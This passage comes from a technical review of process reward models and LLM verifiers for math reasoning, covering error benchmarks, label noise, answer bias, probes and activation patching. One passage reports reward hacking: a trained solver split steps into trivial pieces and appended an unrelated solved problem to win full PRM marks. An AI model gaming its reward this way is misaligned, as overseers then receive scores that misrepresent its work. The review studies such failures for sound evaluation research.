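| Comparison model, Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 3.8% | 4% | 10% | 21% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 9.7% | 12% | 18% | 22% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers | 27.4% | 21% | 28% | 38% |
| Comparison model, PRM800K | People | 38.2% | 33% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 53.9% | 56% | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge | 58.1% | 66% | 77% | 74% |

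On MATH, the three PRMs trained on Monte Carlo or final-answer labels located fewer errors when the answer was right, while the last three located the error about as often either way. Answer-based labels may teach a PRM to accept flaws that don't affect the final answer, but the evidence isn't conclusive because these PRMs also differ in their base models and amounts of data. On OlympiadBench, even the two released PRMs did 7 to 10 points worse on flawed solutions with right answers.

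### Filtering by agreement

Zhang and colleagues trained their released PRMs only on solutions for which Monte Carlo labelling and the judge agreed on where the first error was, or agreed that there was none. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, about 40% met this condition. A PRM trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The judge's labels therefore seem to account for most of the improvement, while filtering gave about the same result with less data.

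For the released PRMs, the team started with 3 million solutions and kept about half. They used hard labels, which worked much better than soft ones after filtering but about the same before it. They found that requiring more than one successful continuation to count a step as correct made results worse. A stricter threshold would catch more errors that continuations repair, but it would also mislabel more sound steps on hard problems.

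The filter should help with flawed solutions that reach the right answer, but mainly by removing them. If Monte Carlo labelling finds no error in the coat student's solution but the judge marks "20% of 80 is 20" as an error, the filter drops the solution because the two disagree. The PRM then learns nothing from that solution about whether the step is sound. It probably learns to recognise such errors from solutions with wrong answers, as a PRM trained on PRM800K must largely do. If the judge also accepts the flawed step, the solution stays in the training data as an example of sound work.

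Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72B version reached 78.3. Their best-of-8 accuracies were 67.6% and 69.3%, both above majority voting. A process reward model can therefore do well on both tests, even though best-of-8 accuracy reflects little of its ability to find errors.

### Inserted flaws

Sun and colleagues also ran PRMs on VAIR, their set of solutions with inserted flaws and right answers. They rejected a solution if any step scored below 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps. It also rejected 20.7% of the sound solutions. Its step gap was therefore 47 points (67.8 minus 20.7), and its answer gap was 26 (93.8 minus 67.8). GPT-5 had a similar step gap but a much larger answer gap, because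 it accepted more of the flawed solutions with right answers.

The test also included the 72B version; GenPRM-7B, which writes a critique of each paragraph before giving a verdict; and Jev, which grades the solution as a whole. They caught 41.6% to 67.8% of the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer. The small Qwen PRM did best, but it also rejected sound solutions more often than the others did, which may explain some of its lead.

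The PRM rejected 49% of solutions with a missing step but only about 21% of sound ones, so Sun and colleagues are too harsh in describing the 49% as essentially chance. The difference between sources may matter more to users. The PRM caught about 75% of the flaws inserted into solutions from GSM8K and MATH, but only 60% of those inserted into ProcessBench solutions, which language models wrote.

The 26-point answer gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the PRM tracks the final answer. When the answer was wrong, the PRM's lowest score so far had on average fallen below 0.5 before the solution was half finished. The answer normally comes at the end, so it could not have caused such early rejections. Much of the gap may instead exist because the control solutions contain errors that are easier to spot than a missing step.

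When the PRM missed a flaw, its lowest score averaged above 0.8, as it did for sound solutions. Raising the threshold a little would therefore catch few of the missed flaws.

Sun and colleagues offer two conjectures about why PRMs miss these flaws. One is that PRMs give too little weight to earlier steps when scoring a new one. In the class problem with the missing step, the addition in "12 + 8 = 20" is correct, so a PRM will detect the gap only if it checks where the 8 came from.

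The other conjecture is that Monte Carlo labels train PRMs to accept gaps that the completer can fill. A capable model that continues from "12 + 8 = 20" will nearly always subtract 20 from 24 and get 4, so the unsupported addition gets a label of 1. This would explain why PRMs do badly on missing and shuffled steps, but it applies less directly to the Qwen PRMs, whose labels also had to agree with a judge's. That filter would remove the wrong label only if the judge flagged the gap, and language models used as graders often do not. Testing a PRM trained on PRM800K would help separate the explanations, since that dataset's labels did not come from a completer.

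### Over-crediting and unbalanced labels

Agrawal and colleagues propose a different cause for PRMs' leniency, which would affect human labels too. Most steps are correct even in failed solutions. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. A model trained to label each step separately can get a low error rate by giving high scores to most steps that look plausible. On PRMBench, which tests scores for individual steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. This PRM was trained on other data, so the imbalance in PRM800K is only indirect evidence about it.

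Their method, PRISM, trains a PRM to compare two possible next steps after the same beginning. If r_good and r_bad are the scores of the correct and incorrect steps, the training loss is

−log σ(r_good − r_bad),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small only when the good step scores well above the bad one, so giving both a high score doesn't help. Many of the bad steps are later steps from the same solution, presented too early. In the class problem, the right step after "24/2 = 12" is "24/3 = 8", and the bad one could be "12 + 8 = 20", which is true but relies on an 8 that nobody has derived. This closely resembles VAIR's missing steps, so PRISM looks like a promising way to teach PRMs to notice them.

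After this training, the PRM accepted 47% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench, down from 69%, while its rejections of correct steps rose from 4% to 13%. The new PRM had a better trade-off between the two errors across a range of thresholds, so the change was more than a stricter threshold. Adding the early steps without the comparisons lowered false acceptances only to 67%. Some of the extra rejections may come from the method itself, because moving a later step earlier does not always make it invalid. For example, the two divisions in the class problem can come in either order, but the method could still present "24/3 = 8" as a bad first step. Agrawal and colleagues do not report separate results for flawed solutions with right answers, so it is unclear how much PRISM would help with them.

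### Noise in Monte Carlo labels

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors in Monte Carlo labels by comparing them with the human labels in ProcessBench. The Monte Carlo labels placed the first error too early mainly on problems that the completer could seldom solve. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a strong completer, the labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved. This supports the account that strong models repair bad steps, and it means that a better completer produces fewer labels that are too early, but as many or even more that are too late.

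Their correction divides a step's success rate c_t by s, the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and caps the result at 1:

corrected label = min(c_t / s, 1).

They apply this correction to the two steps before the apparent first error, where late labels are most likely. In the solution ending in 96, one in eight continuations might recover from "80 + 16 = 96". If the completer nearly always solves the coat problem from scratch, the corrected label for that step is about 0.13 instead of 1.

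A PRM trained on 197,000 such samples averaged an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. But it passed only 48% of the sound solutions in OlympiadBench, compared with 87% for the PRM trained on human labels, so it would be a poor choice where false rejections are a serious problem.

The correction does not help with flawed solutions that reach the right answer, because Ding and colleagues do not label the steps in those solutions individually. To save computation, they take right-answer solutions to problems that the model usually solves and treat every step as correct. They argue that these solutions contain few errors, which is reasonable for easy problems, but training on any flawed ones still teaches the PRM to accept their errors.

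### Training without step labels or known answers

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a PRM without step labels, using only whether each final answer is right. After each step, the PRM estimates the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. They first used the highest p_t as the estimate for the whole solution and trained it to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The PRM soon gave useful scores only at the last step, because it could predict whether the answer was right from the answer alone.

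One method replaces the maximum of the steps' error probabilities, p_t, with a weighted average in which step t has a weight proportional to exp(p_t/α). Steps with higher error probabilities get more weight, but every step gets some, and a larger α makes the weights more equal. If a two-step solution has error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, setting α = 1 gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69 and an overall estimate of 0.65. With solutions from Math-Shepherd, this method averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 29.1 for SCAN's corrections on the same data.

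The method assumes that a solution with a correct answer contains no errors, so it would train the PRM to give every step of the coat student's solution a low error probability. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In another experiment, they gave each PRM800K solution a single label, based on whether human annotators had found any error in it. With these labels, their method nearly matched a PRM trained on all the step labels. One label per solution may be enough to train a PRM to locate errors, provided that the label reflects whether the steps are correct.

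In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) label training data without using known answers. They had Qwen3-32B check every step of a solution 16 times, took the majority verdict on each step, and trained a 14B PRM on the results. The PRM averaged an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 when the labelling model could see the correct answer. They argue that seeing the correct answer makes the labeller judge steps by the outcome, so it passes flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound ones when that answer is wrong.

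The comparison does not establish that explanation, though it is plausible. A single check without the known answer gave 63.9, so seeing the answer seems to have helped more than it hurt. The gain over 66.4 may come entirely from voting, and there is no test of voting with the answer visible to check this. The results also do not show whether the PRM got better specifically at finding flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

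Hiding the answer does not prevent answer matching, because the labelling model can often solve the problem itself. Voting corrects occasional oversights but reinforces common ones. If a model passes a flawed step in 30% of its checks, a majority of 16 independent checks will pass it about 3% of the time. If the model passes it in 70% of its checks, the majority will pass it about 93% of the time. Missing steps are likely to be in the second group, since most language models usually accept them.

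Rahman and colleagues also trained a problem-solving model on rewards from a PRM that explains its verdicts. The model averaged 47.4% on six sets of math problems, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers. Both figures measure only final answers, so they do not show whether the reasoning improved. Some versions of the reward were also easy to exploit. When part of it depended on the share of steps that the PRM judged correct, the model learned to split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the researchers did not restrict the format, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the PRM gave full marks for that problem instead of grading the original.

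## Finding out what drives a particular verifier's verdicts

Acceptance rates show how often a verifier passes flawed solutions, but not why. A verifier that passes the coat student's solution may have compared answers, detected a mistake and passed the solution anyway, or never checked the steps. How to fix the verifier depends on the cause. For example, a stricter marking scheme might stop it from passing solutions despite errors it has detected, but would do little about errors it has missed.

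The easiest way to investigate a verifier's verdicts is to read its explanations. Changing its input and seeing how its verdicts change takes more work but gives better evidence of what causes them. Both methods work on any model. Examining the model's computation requires access to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can do this only with open models.

### Reading the explanations

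Sun and colleagues gave each grader's written reasoning two labels, one for how the grader went about the task and one for how it treated the flaw.

| Label | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| *Approach* | |
| Independent solving | Solves the problem itself, then compares the result with the solution |
| Step tracing | Goes through the solution line by line without solving the problem first |
| *Treatment of the flaw* | |
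| Blind endorsement | Misses the flaw and approves the step |
| Forced rationalisation | Notices something odd, then invents a reason to accept it |
| Strict rejection | Identifies the flaw and penalises it |

In one of their examples of blind endorsement, GPT-oss-20B had to check a simplification of 7a³(3a² − a) − 8a(2a − 4). The solution cited made-up rules such as an "Axiom of Distributional Necessity", then stated the right answer, 21a⁵ − 7a⁴ − 16a² + 32a. GPT-oss-20B called the explanation "verbose but essentially correct".

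One of the same model's verdicts is an example of forced rationalisation. Firefighters have raised $2,100 in three hours, and the task is to find how long they need to raise $6,300. The verifier flagged that the solution never calculated an hourly rate, but accepted it because the answer, 9 hours, was right.

Some transcripts are hard to classify. Sun and colleagues label GPT-5.4's response to the scrambled solution about Jake's 52-hour show as both independent solving and blind endorsement. The first label clearly fits, but the second fits less well because GPT-5.4 noticed the scrambled order, which is closer to their definition of forced rationalisation.

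A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did most of the labelling. When people labelled 100 of the same transcripts, their labels matched the model's in 73% of cases for the approach and 75% for the treatment of the flaw. These figures are only modestly better than the 62% and 65% that always choosing the most common label would have given. The model labelled 47 transcripts as independent solving, but people agreed on only 29 of those. Its labels may be good enough for comparing large groups of transcripts, but anyone diagnosing a single verifier would do better to read a hundred explanations themselves.

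The labels also don't cover a verifier that solves the problem first and then checks every step carefully, because the instructions to Claude Haiku describe independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the student's steps. It would be clearer to record separately whether the verifier solved the problem, whether it tested the steps, and whether it named the planted flaw.

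Sun and colleagues found that graders often solved the problem themselves when the solution was flawed, whether its answer was right or wrong, but less often when it was sound. Perhaps confusing reasoning gives a verifier more reason to start afresh. The graders often endorsed or rationalised the flaws when the answer was right, but rarely when it was wrong. Answer confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so could the more obvious errors in many of the wrong-answer solutions.

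### Signs of solve-and-compare

A verifier that compares a solution with its own answer will reject correct answers when its own is wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, looked for this in GPT-4o's explanations. They sampled 5,000 solutions with correct answers at each of several difficulty levels. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether GPT-4o had worked out its own solution and whether that solution contained a mistake. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers contained a mistake in its own solution.

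In one case, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of them the same colour, and the bags end up with the same contents only if he moves one of those two, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o correctly counted two working choices out of six, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the right answer.

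The 39.1% does not measure how often solve-and-compare caused a false rejection. GPT-4.1-mini was told to count any claim about what is true in the problem as a partial solution, so the figure could include cases where the verifier miscalculated while checking a single step. Zhou and colleagues also define a right solution by its final answer alone, so some of the rejected solutions may have had flawed steps that GPT-4o was right to object to. The other 60.9% of false rejections contained no such mistake, so they need another explanation.

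A tester can also check for solve-and-compare without reading any explanations, by having the verifier solve each problem in a separate session. If the verifier rejects right answers mainly on the problems it gets wrong, it is probably comparing them with its own answers. This evidence is only a correlation, though, because the steps in hard problems are also harder to check.

Solve-and-compare can do worse than chance when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It will reject every right answer and accept wrong answers that match its own, which is half of them if its mistakes are spread evenly. Its accuracy is then 0% on right answers and 50% on wrong ones, an average of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance accuracy on hard logic and reading problems and offer this explanation.

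### Why an explanation may not show the cause

A model's explanation may not describe the computation behind its verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* examined cases where Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted or rejected steps in ProcessBench. When the model accepted a faulty step, its explanation tended to repeat the step instead of recalculating it. When it rejected a sound one, its explanation treated minor style issues as errors. The paper suggests that the model may already lean towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes about it. If so, the explanation for overlooking a flaw would result from the verdict rather than cause it.

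The researchers tested this idea by altering the model's internal state just before it wrote about each step, and they could make it stricter or more lenient. This supports their account, but a verifier that rejects more steps is not necessarily better at finding errors.

Many companies release only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning, so Sun and colleagues had to label the summary for these models. The summary may leave out a check the model made or a doubt it dismissed.

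Explanations are more informative about what a verifier noticed than about what it missed. If a verifier mentions the missing hourly rate in its explanation but still accepts the solution, it found the flaw and let it pass. But even if it says the answer is right, that does not prove that a wrong answer would have changed the verdict, which can only be tested by changing the answer.

### Changing the answer

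Sun and colleagues took solutions that open models had accepted, all of which had flawed steps but correct final answers. Where the answer was a whole number N, they changed it to N + 1 and left the steps alone. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed, ranged from 50.5% for Qwen3-4B to 87.3% for Qwen3-235B.

The right answer therefore made a difference in many of these cases. But Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the flawed solutions when the answer was also wrong. Sun and colleagues describe the right answer as causally necessary for these failures, which is too strong for the solutions that Qwen3-4B accepted either way. General leniency or a failure to read the solution carefully could explain those verdicts.

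Changing the final answer to 20 also makes it contradict an earlier line in Jake's solution, 52 − 33 = 19. A verifier could spot that contradiction without solving the problem or knowing the right answer. A small edit can also change a verdict for no good reason, so a flip rate needs a baseline, such as how often verdicts change after a harmless edit like replacing "19" with "19 hours".

A two-by-two test can separate the effect of the working from the effect of the answer. The tester tells the verifier to judge only the working and ignore the answer line, then shows it four versions of each solution. For the coat problem, the sound working is "80 ÷ 0.8 = 100" and the flawed working is "20% of 80 is 20, so 80 + 20 = 100". Each appears once with the answer line "100" and once with "110". Suppose the verifier accepts the four versions at the following rates over many such problems.

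| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound working | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Flawed working | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| **Effect of the steps** | 35 points | 55 points | |

On average, sound working raises acceptance by 45 points and a correct answer line raises it by 40, so this verifier responds to both about equally. As with the step gap and answer gap, a perfect step checker would score 100 for working and 0 for the answer line, and a perfect answer matcher would score 0 and 100.

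The instruction to ignore the answer line is essential. Without it, even a perfect step checker should reject sound working followed by the wrong answer, so the answer would appear to affect its verdicts.

In this test, a verifier could still match the number 100 where it appears in the working and ignore the answer line. The pair of circle problems described earlier avoids this weakness for flawed solutions, because the same wrong formula gives a right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other.

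Another option is to hide the answer by removing the answer line and any other statement of the result. The coat solution would then end at "20% of 80 is 20, so add 20 to 80." If the verifier rejects this version but accepts the full one, seeing the answer probably influenced it. If it accepts both, it may still be judging the final answer, because it can easily do the addition and compare the total with its own answer.

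### Hiding the steps

Testers can also hide the steps and show only the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* did this with ten judge models. The solver, Qwen3-8B, had answered 23.2% of one set of factual questions correctly. The table shows how often three judges accepted its answers.

| Judge | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
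| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The reasoning influenced all three judges. It made Qwen3-8B accept many more wrong answers, while it helped the two stronger judges reject them. But the stronger judges also rejected more correct answers. Claude's wrongful rejections rose from 2.2% to 10.2% of all its verdicts.

A verdict can depend on the reasoning steps without depending on whether they are valid. The researchers also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made it less fluent but not false. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. False facts had a larger effect, so the judges also responded to accuracy. But some of what looks like step checking may be a response to how fluent the reasoning is.

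### Supplying a false reference

Some verifiers receive a reference answer. When the reference is correct, a verifier that only compares answers with it will usually reach the same verdicts as one that solves the problem. A tester can tell them apart by supplying a false reference and checking whether the verifier accepts answers that match it.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using 1,151 physics questions from school examinations and university textbooks. Five models marked answers written by GPT-3.5. A language model made the false references by corrupting the true solutions, for example by multiplying a result by ten, doubling it or reversing its sign. The table shows how far the average of the five models' marks was from the human mark, as a share of the marks available, and the rank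 correlation between the two, where 1 would mean that they ranked the answers identically.

| Reference given to the models | Average error | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| True solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| False solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |

The fairest comparison is between the true and false solutions, because the models had the same marking instructions with both. The error was nearly four times as large with the false solution as with the true one. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks.

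Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the reference instead of evaluating the physics. But the instructions told the models to compare the answer with the model solution and be strict about what earned credit, and the models had to return a mark without writing out any reasoning. The experiment shows that a false reference can override a right answer under these conditions. It doesn't show that the models would be unable to check the physics if asked.

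The rank correlations suggest that the models did not rely on the false result alone. A grader that did would reject right and wrong answers alike, so it could not rank them well. The models may have used their own knowledge of physics, the student's working, or the uncorrupted parts of the reference. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges can also fail to follow a reference. They gave thirteen models factual questions with either the original reference or a false one, and asked them to judge candidate answers against the reference provided. Each candidate matched either the original reference or the false one. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the false reference and the candidate were "Bing Russell". The judge should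 have accepted the candidate, but rejected it because the true answer is Shere Khan. On one question set, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of candidates that matched a randomly chosen false reference, while GPT-5 accepted 98.7%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to judges relying on their own knowledge instead of the reference. Their detailed results suggest that this explanation fits some judges better than others. The next table covers science questions with randomly chosen false references. On these questions, a judge that follows its instructions should reject the true answer and accept the one that matches the reference.

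| Judge | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the answer matching the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |

GPT-5 followed the reference, while Qwen-2.5-72B often accepted the true answer even though the reference contradicted it. GPT-4o rejected most true answers and most answers that matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. If it had simply ignored the reference, it would have accepted the true answers.

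The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider how plausible their false references were. When Lee and colleagues used plausible false answers instead of random ones, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of matching candidates on the first question set, up from 26.8%. A physics result that is twice the correct value is also plausible, especially to a model that has no room to recalculate it. Judges may therefore follow a false reference mainly when they can't easily tell that it is false.

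Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the difference in accuracy between true and random false references from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason before answering increased the difference slightly, to 40.3 points. The researchers read 50 transcripts in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had put its own knowledge above the reference. They chose only such cases, so this explains those failures but does not show how common they are.

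Giving a verifier false reference answers can show whether it relies on the reference or on its own answer, but shows little about whether it checks the reasoning steps. GPT-5 could follow every reference and still accept the coat student's solution, because the solution's final answer matches the true reference.

### What probes find inside a model

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from those numbers. In this case, it estimates the probability that a solution is valid as

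σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the logistic function. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information related to validity.

Sun and colleagues took the verifier's activations at the end of the solution, before it had written anything. They trained a probe on cases where the verdict was right, which were sound solutions the model had accepted and flawed ones it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new cases of the same kind, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions the model had accepted. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning.

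A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the solution's validity, since the model accepted every valid solution in the training cases and rejected every invalid one. Such a probe would classify most of the fooled cases as valid, because the model accepted them, and so would score below 50%.

The mix of flaws could also explain part of the drop. At the detection rates reported for GPT-oss-20B, shuffled and missing steps would make up about 27% of the flawed solutions it rejected, but 77% of those it accepted. A probe trained mainly on circular arguments and missing premises might well fail on shuffled and missing steps, whatever the final answer. When Sun and colleagues retrained the probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to chance, which rules out some statistical artefacts but neither of these explanations.

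They also trained a probe on all three groups, including the fooled cases. It still did little better than chance on those cases, which they describe as linearly inseparable from valid reasoning. But their breakdown by kind of flaw shows that the probe can separate some of them. GPT-oss-20B's verdicts caught 23% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe caught 84%. Of every 100 shuffled solutions, then, the verdicts were fooled by 77, and the probe must have caught at least 61 of those, or about 79%. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the verdicts, so an average near chance can hide large differences between kinds of flaw.

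Sun and colleagues take the result for shuffled steps as evidence that the model detects the disorder internally but accepts the solution anyway. They may be right, but a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. A shuffled solution often ends on a line that would normally come earlier, and a probe reading the last token could detect this even if it didn't affect the verdict.

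Another set of probes followed the verifier's activations as it wrote its reasoning. The estimated probability that the solution was valid stayed near 1 for accepted sound solutions and near 0 for rejected flawed ones. For flawed solutions that the verifier accepted, the average estimate started at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. If these probes were tracking the coming verdict, at least some of these acceptances were not settled before the verifier began to write. But the average could combine some verdicts that were settled early with others that changed later.

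### What patching adds

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the verdict. Sun and colleagues ran the model on a solution with the answer N + 1 and saved the activations at the position of the answer. They then ran it on the original solution, replaced the activations at the same position with the saved ones, and let the model write its verdict. They did this at all layers together, and separately at the layer where the probe had been most accurate. The table compares the resulting flip rates with those from changing the answer in the text.

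| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced at all layers | Activations replaced at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Replacing the activations at all layers flipped between 52% and 86% of the verdicts. This is strong evidence that the answer affects the verdict, but it adds little to the evidence from the simpler text edit. Later parts of the model receive almost the same information either way, so the flip rates should be similar. The single-layer result is more informative because it shows that information about the answer still influences the verdict at a layer where the probe works well.

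It is harder to tell what the verifier does once the right answer is replaced. Changing N to N + 1 removes a misleading clue, but it also gives the verifier a wrong answer to find. In the algebra problem, the patch changed 21a⁵ to 22a⁵, and GPT-oss-20B rejected the solution because the coefficient should have been 21. The planted flaw was a set of invented axioms, and the published excerpt contains no objection to them.

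Sun and colleagues nevertheless count this response as a "strict rejection", a label meant for cases where the verifier identifies a flaw in the reasoning. They report that strict rejections rose sharply after patching, but an unknown share of these may be objections to the new wrong answer, so the increase does not show that the verifiers began to check the steps.

Changing a solution's final answer does not always remove the correct answer from the rest of the text. In the firefighters' problem, the patch changed the answer from 9 to 10, but the solution still mentioned a "9-hour commitment". The verifier accepted the solution and called the answer correct. It may have relied on the remaining text, or it may not have checked the answer at all.

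The flip rates for the four kinds of flaw ranged from 40% to 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Sun and colleagues see this as evidence that the right answer contributes to each kind of failure. The result fits answer matching equally well, since a verifier that compares answers would reject N + 1 whatever was wrong with the steps. The similar rates do not show that the verifier could have found any of the flaws.

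A better experiment would remove the answer without making it wrong. The tester could blank out the answer everywhere in a copy of the solution, use activations from that copy, and count how many explanations name the planted flaw. If the verifier now flags the missing hourly rate, seeing the right answer had been causing it to accept the gap. If it still accepts the solution, something other than seeing the right answer kept it from rejecting the flaw.

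## Deciding when solving and comparing is good enough

If only the final answer matters, solving the problem independently and comparing answers is a useful check. There are many ways to get the coat's original price wrong, and few of them give the same wrong price, so two independent solutions that both give 100 are probably right.

Some current systems tell their verifiers to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which AI agents bid to work on a problem. One of its three verifier prompts for olympiad mathematics, "Blind Re-Derive", gives the verifier the problem and the claimed answer but not the derivation. The verifier must solve the problem from scratch and accept only if the answers match. Another prompt has the verifier audit the steps, so the system doesn't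 rely on comparison alone. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) includes a similar check in a list for verifiers and also advises breaking the problem down differently the second time.

The verifier in *ODSA* also sees only the answer. *ODSA* tells the model directing the search that two matching answers are evidence only if the workers reached them independently, and that early agreement usually means both took the same obvious route. This is good advice, but ODSA can't follow it fully because one language model plays every role. In a test on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, removing verification lowered accuracy by 4.0 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 3.3 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but raised it by 3.3 with Gemma 4. All three differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the test doesn't show whether verification helped.

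### A simple model of solve-and-compare

In a simplified model, a verifier solves a problem correctly with probability s. When it gets the problem wrong, its answer matches a wrong candidate answer with probability m. It accepts a solution only if the two answers match, so it rejects a right answer with probability 1 − s and accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − s)m. It accepts with probability s any solution that has the right answer, even if the reasoning is flawed.

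Suppose the verifier judges 1,000 solutions, of which 600 have the right answer, and 120 of those 600 contain a flawed step. The table shows what it accepts if s = 0.9.

| | All solutions | Accepted if m = 0.1 | Accepted if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound steps | 480 | 432 | 432 |
| Right answer, flawed steps | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Wrong answer | 400 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 544 | 560 |
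| Share with the right answer | 60% | 99% | 96% |
| Share with sound steps | 48% | 79% | 77% |

This is an excellent filter for someone who needs only answers, since it raises the share of right answers from 60% to 99% while wrongly rejecting 60 right ones. But about one in five accepted solutions is still bad for someone who needs sound reasoning, and a better verifier would hardly help. Even with s = 1, it would accept all 600 right answers, of which 80% are sound. The sound share of accepted solutions cannot exceed 1 − F, where F is the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. On the olympiad problems discussed earlier, F was often between a third and a half, so answer matching could not raise the sound share much above two thirds.

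The same model shows how strong the evidence from a match is. A match multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

s / ((1 − s)m),

which is 90 in the first case and 18 in the second. It tells us nothing about the steps behind a right answer, because sound and flawed solutions match equally often.

If the verifier is weak enough, a match between its answer and the one it is judging is evidence that the answer is wrong. Let s be the chance that the verifier solves the problem correctly and m the chance that two wrong answers match. A match is evidence of a wrong answer when s is below m/(1 + m), which is 9% if m = 0.1 and 33% if m = 0.5. On a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match, so m = 1 and the verifier has to be right more than half the time for a match to be evidence that the answer is right.

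The model's least realistic assumption is that the verifier is equally likely to fail whether or not the solver did. Language models tend to fail on the same hard problems. In the example, the verifier gets 100 of the 1,000 problems wrong. If all 100 were among the 400 that the solver got wrong, the verifier would accept every right answer and, with m = 0.5, 50 wrong ones. The share of right answers among those accepted would be 92% instead of 96%. Anyone estimating s should therefore measure it separately on problems that the solver gets wrong, since it can be high on average but low on those problems.

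### How often two models make the same mistake

On multiple-choice questions, m can be very high. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. With m = 0.87, the verifier in the example would accept about 35 wrong answers instead of 4, and 94% of the answers it accepted would be right.

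Questions with numerical answers should have a lower m, because there are more ways to be wrong. But a common misconception can lead many solvers to the same wrong number. For example, anyone who takes 20% of the coat's sale price and does the arithmetic correctly gets 96.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on questions with three wrong options, where random errors would coincide a third of the time. The models' errors coincided substantially more often, and those of two closely related Llama models coincided 97% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, so replacing a verifier with a better one may raise both s and m. The replacement will usually still be worthwhile. For example, raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the chance that the verifier gets a problem wrong, so m would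 have to double to cancel the benefit.

A verifier from another developer may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions, both with high confidence. The sample was small, and a test based on 12 shared wrong answers was not statistically significant.

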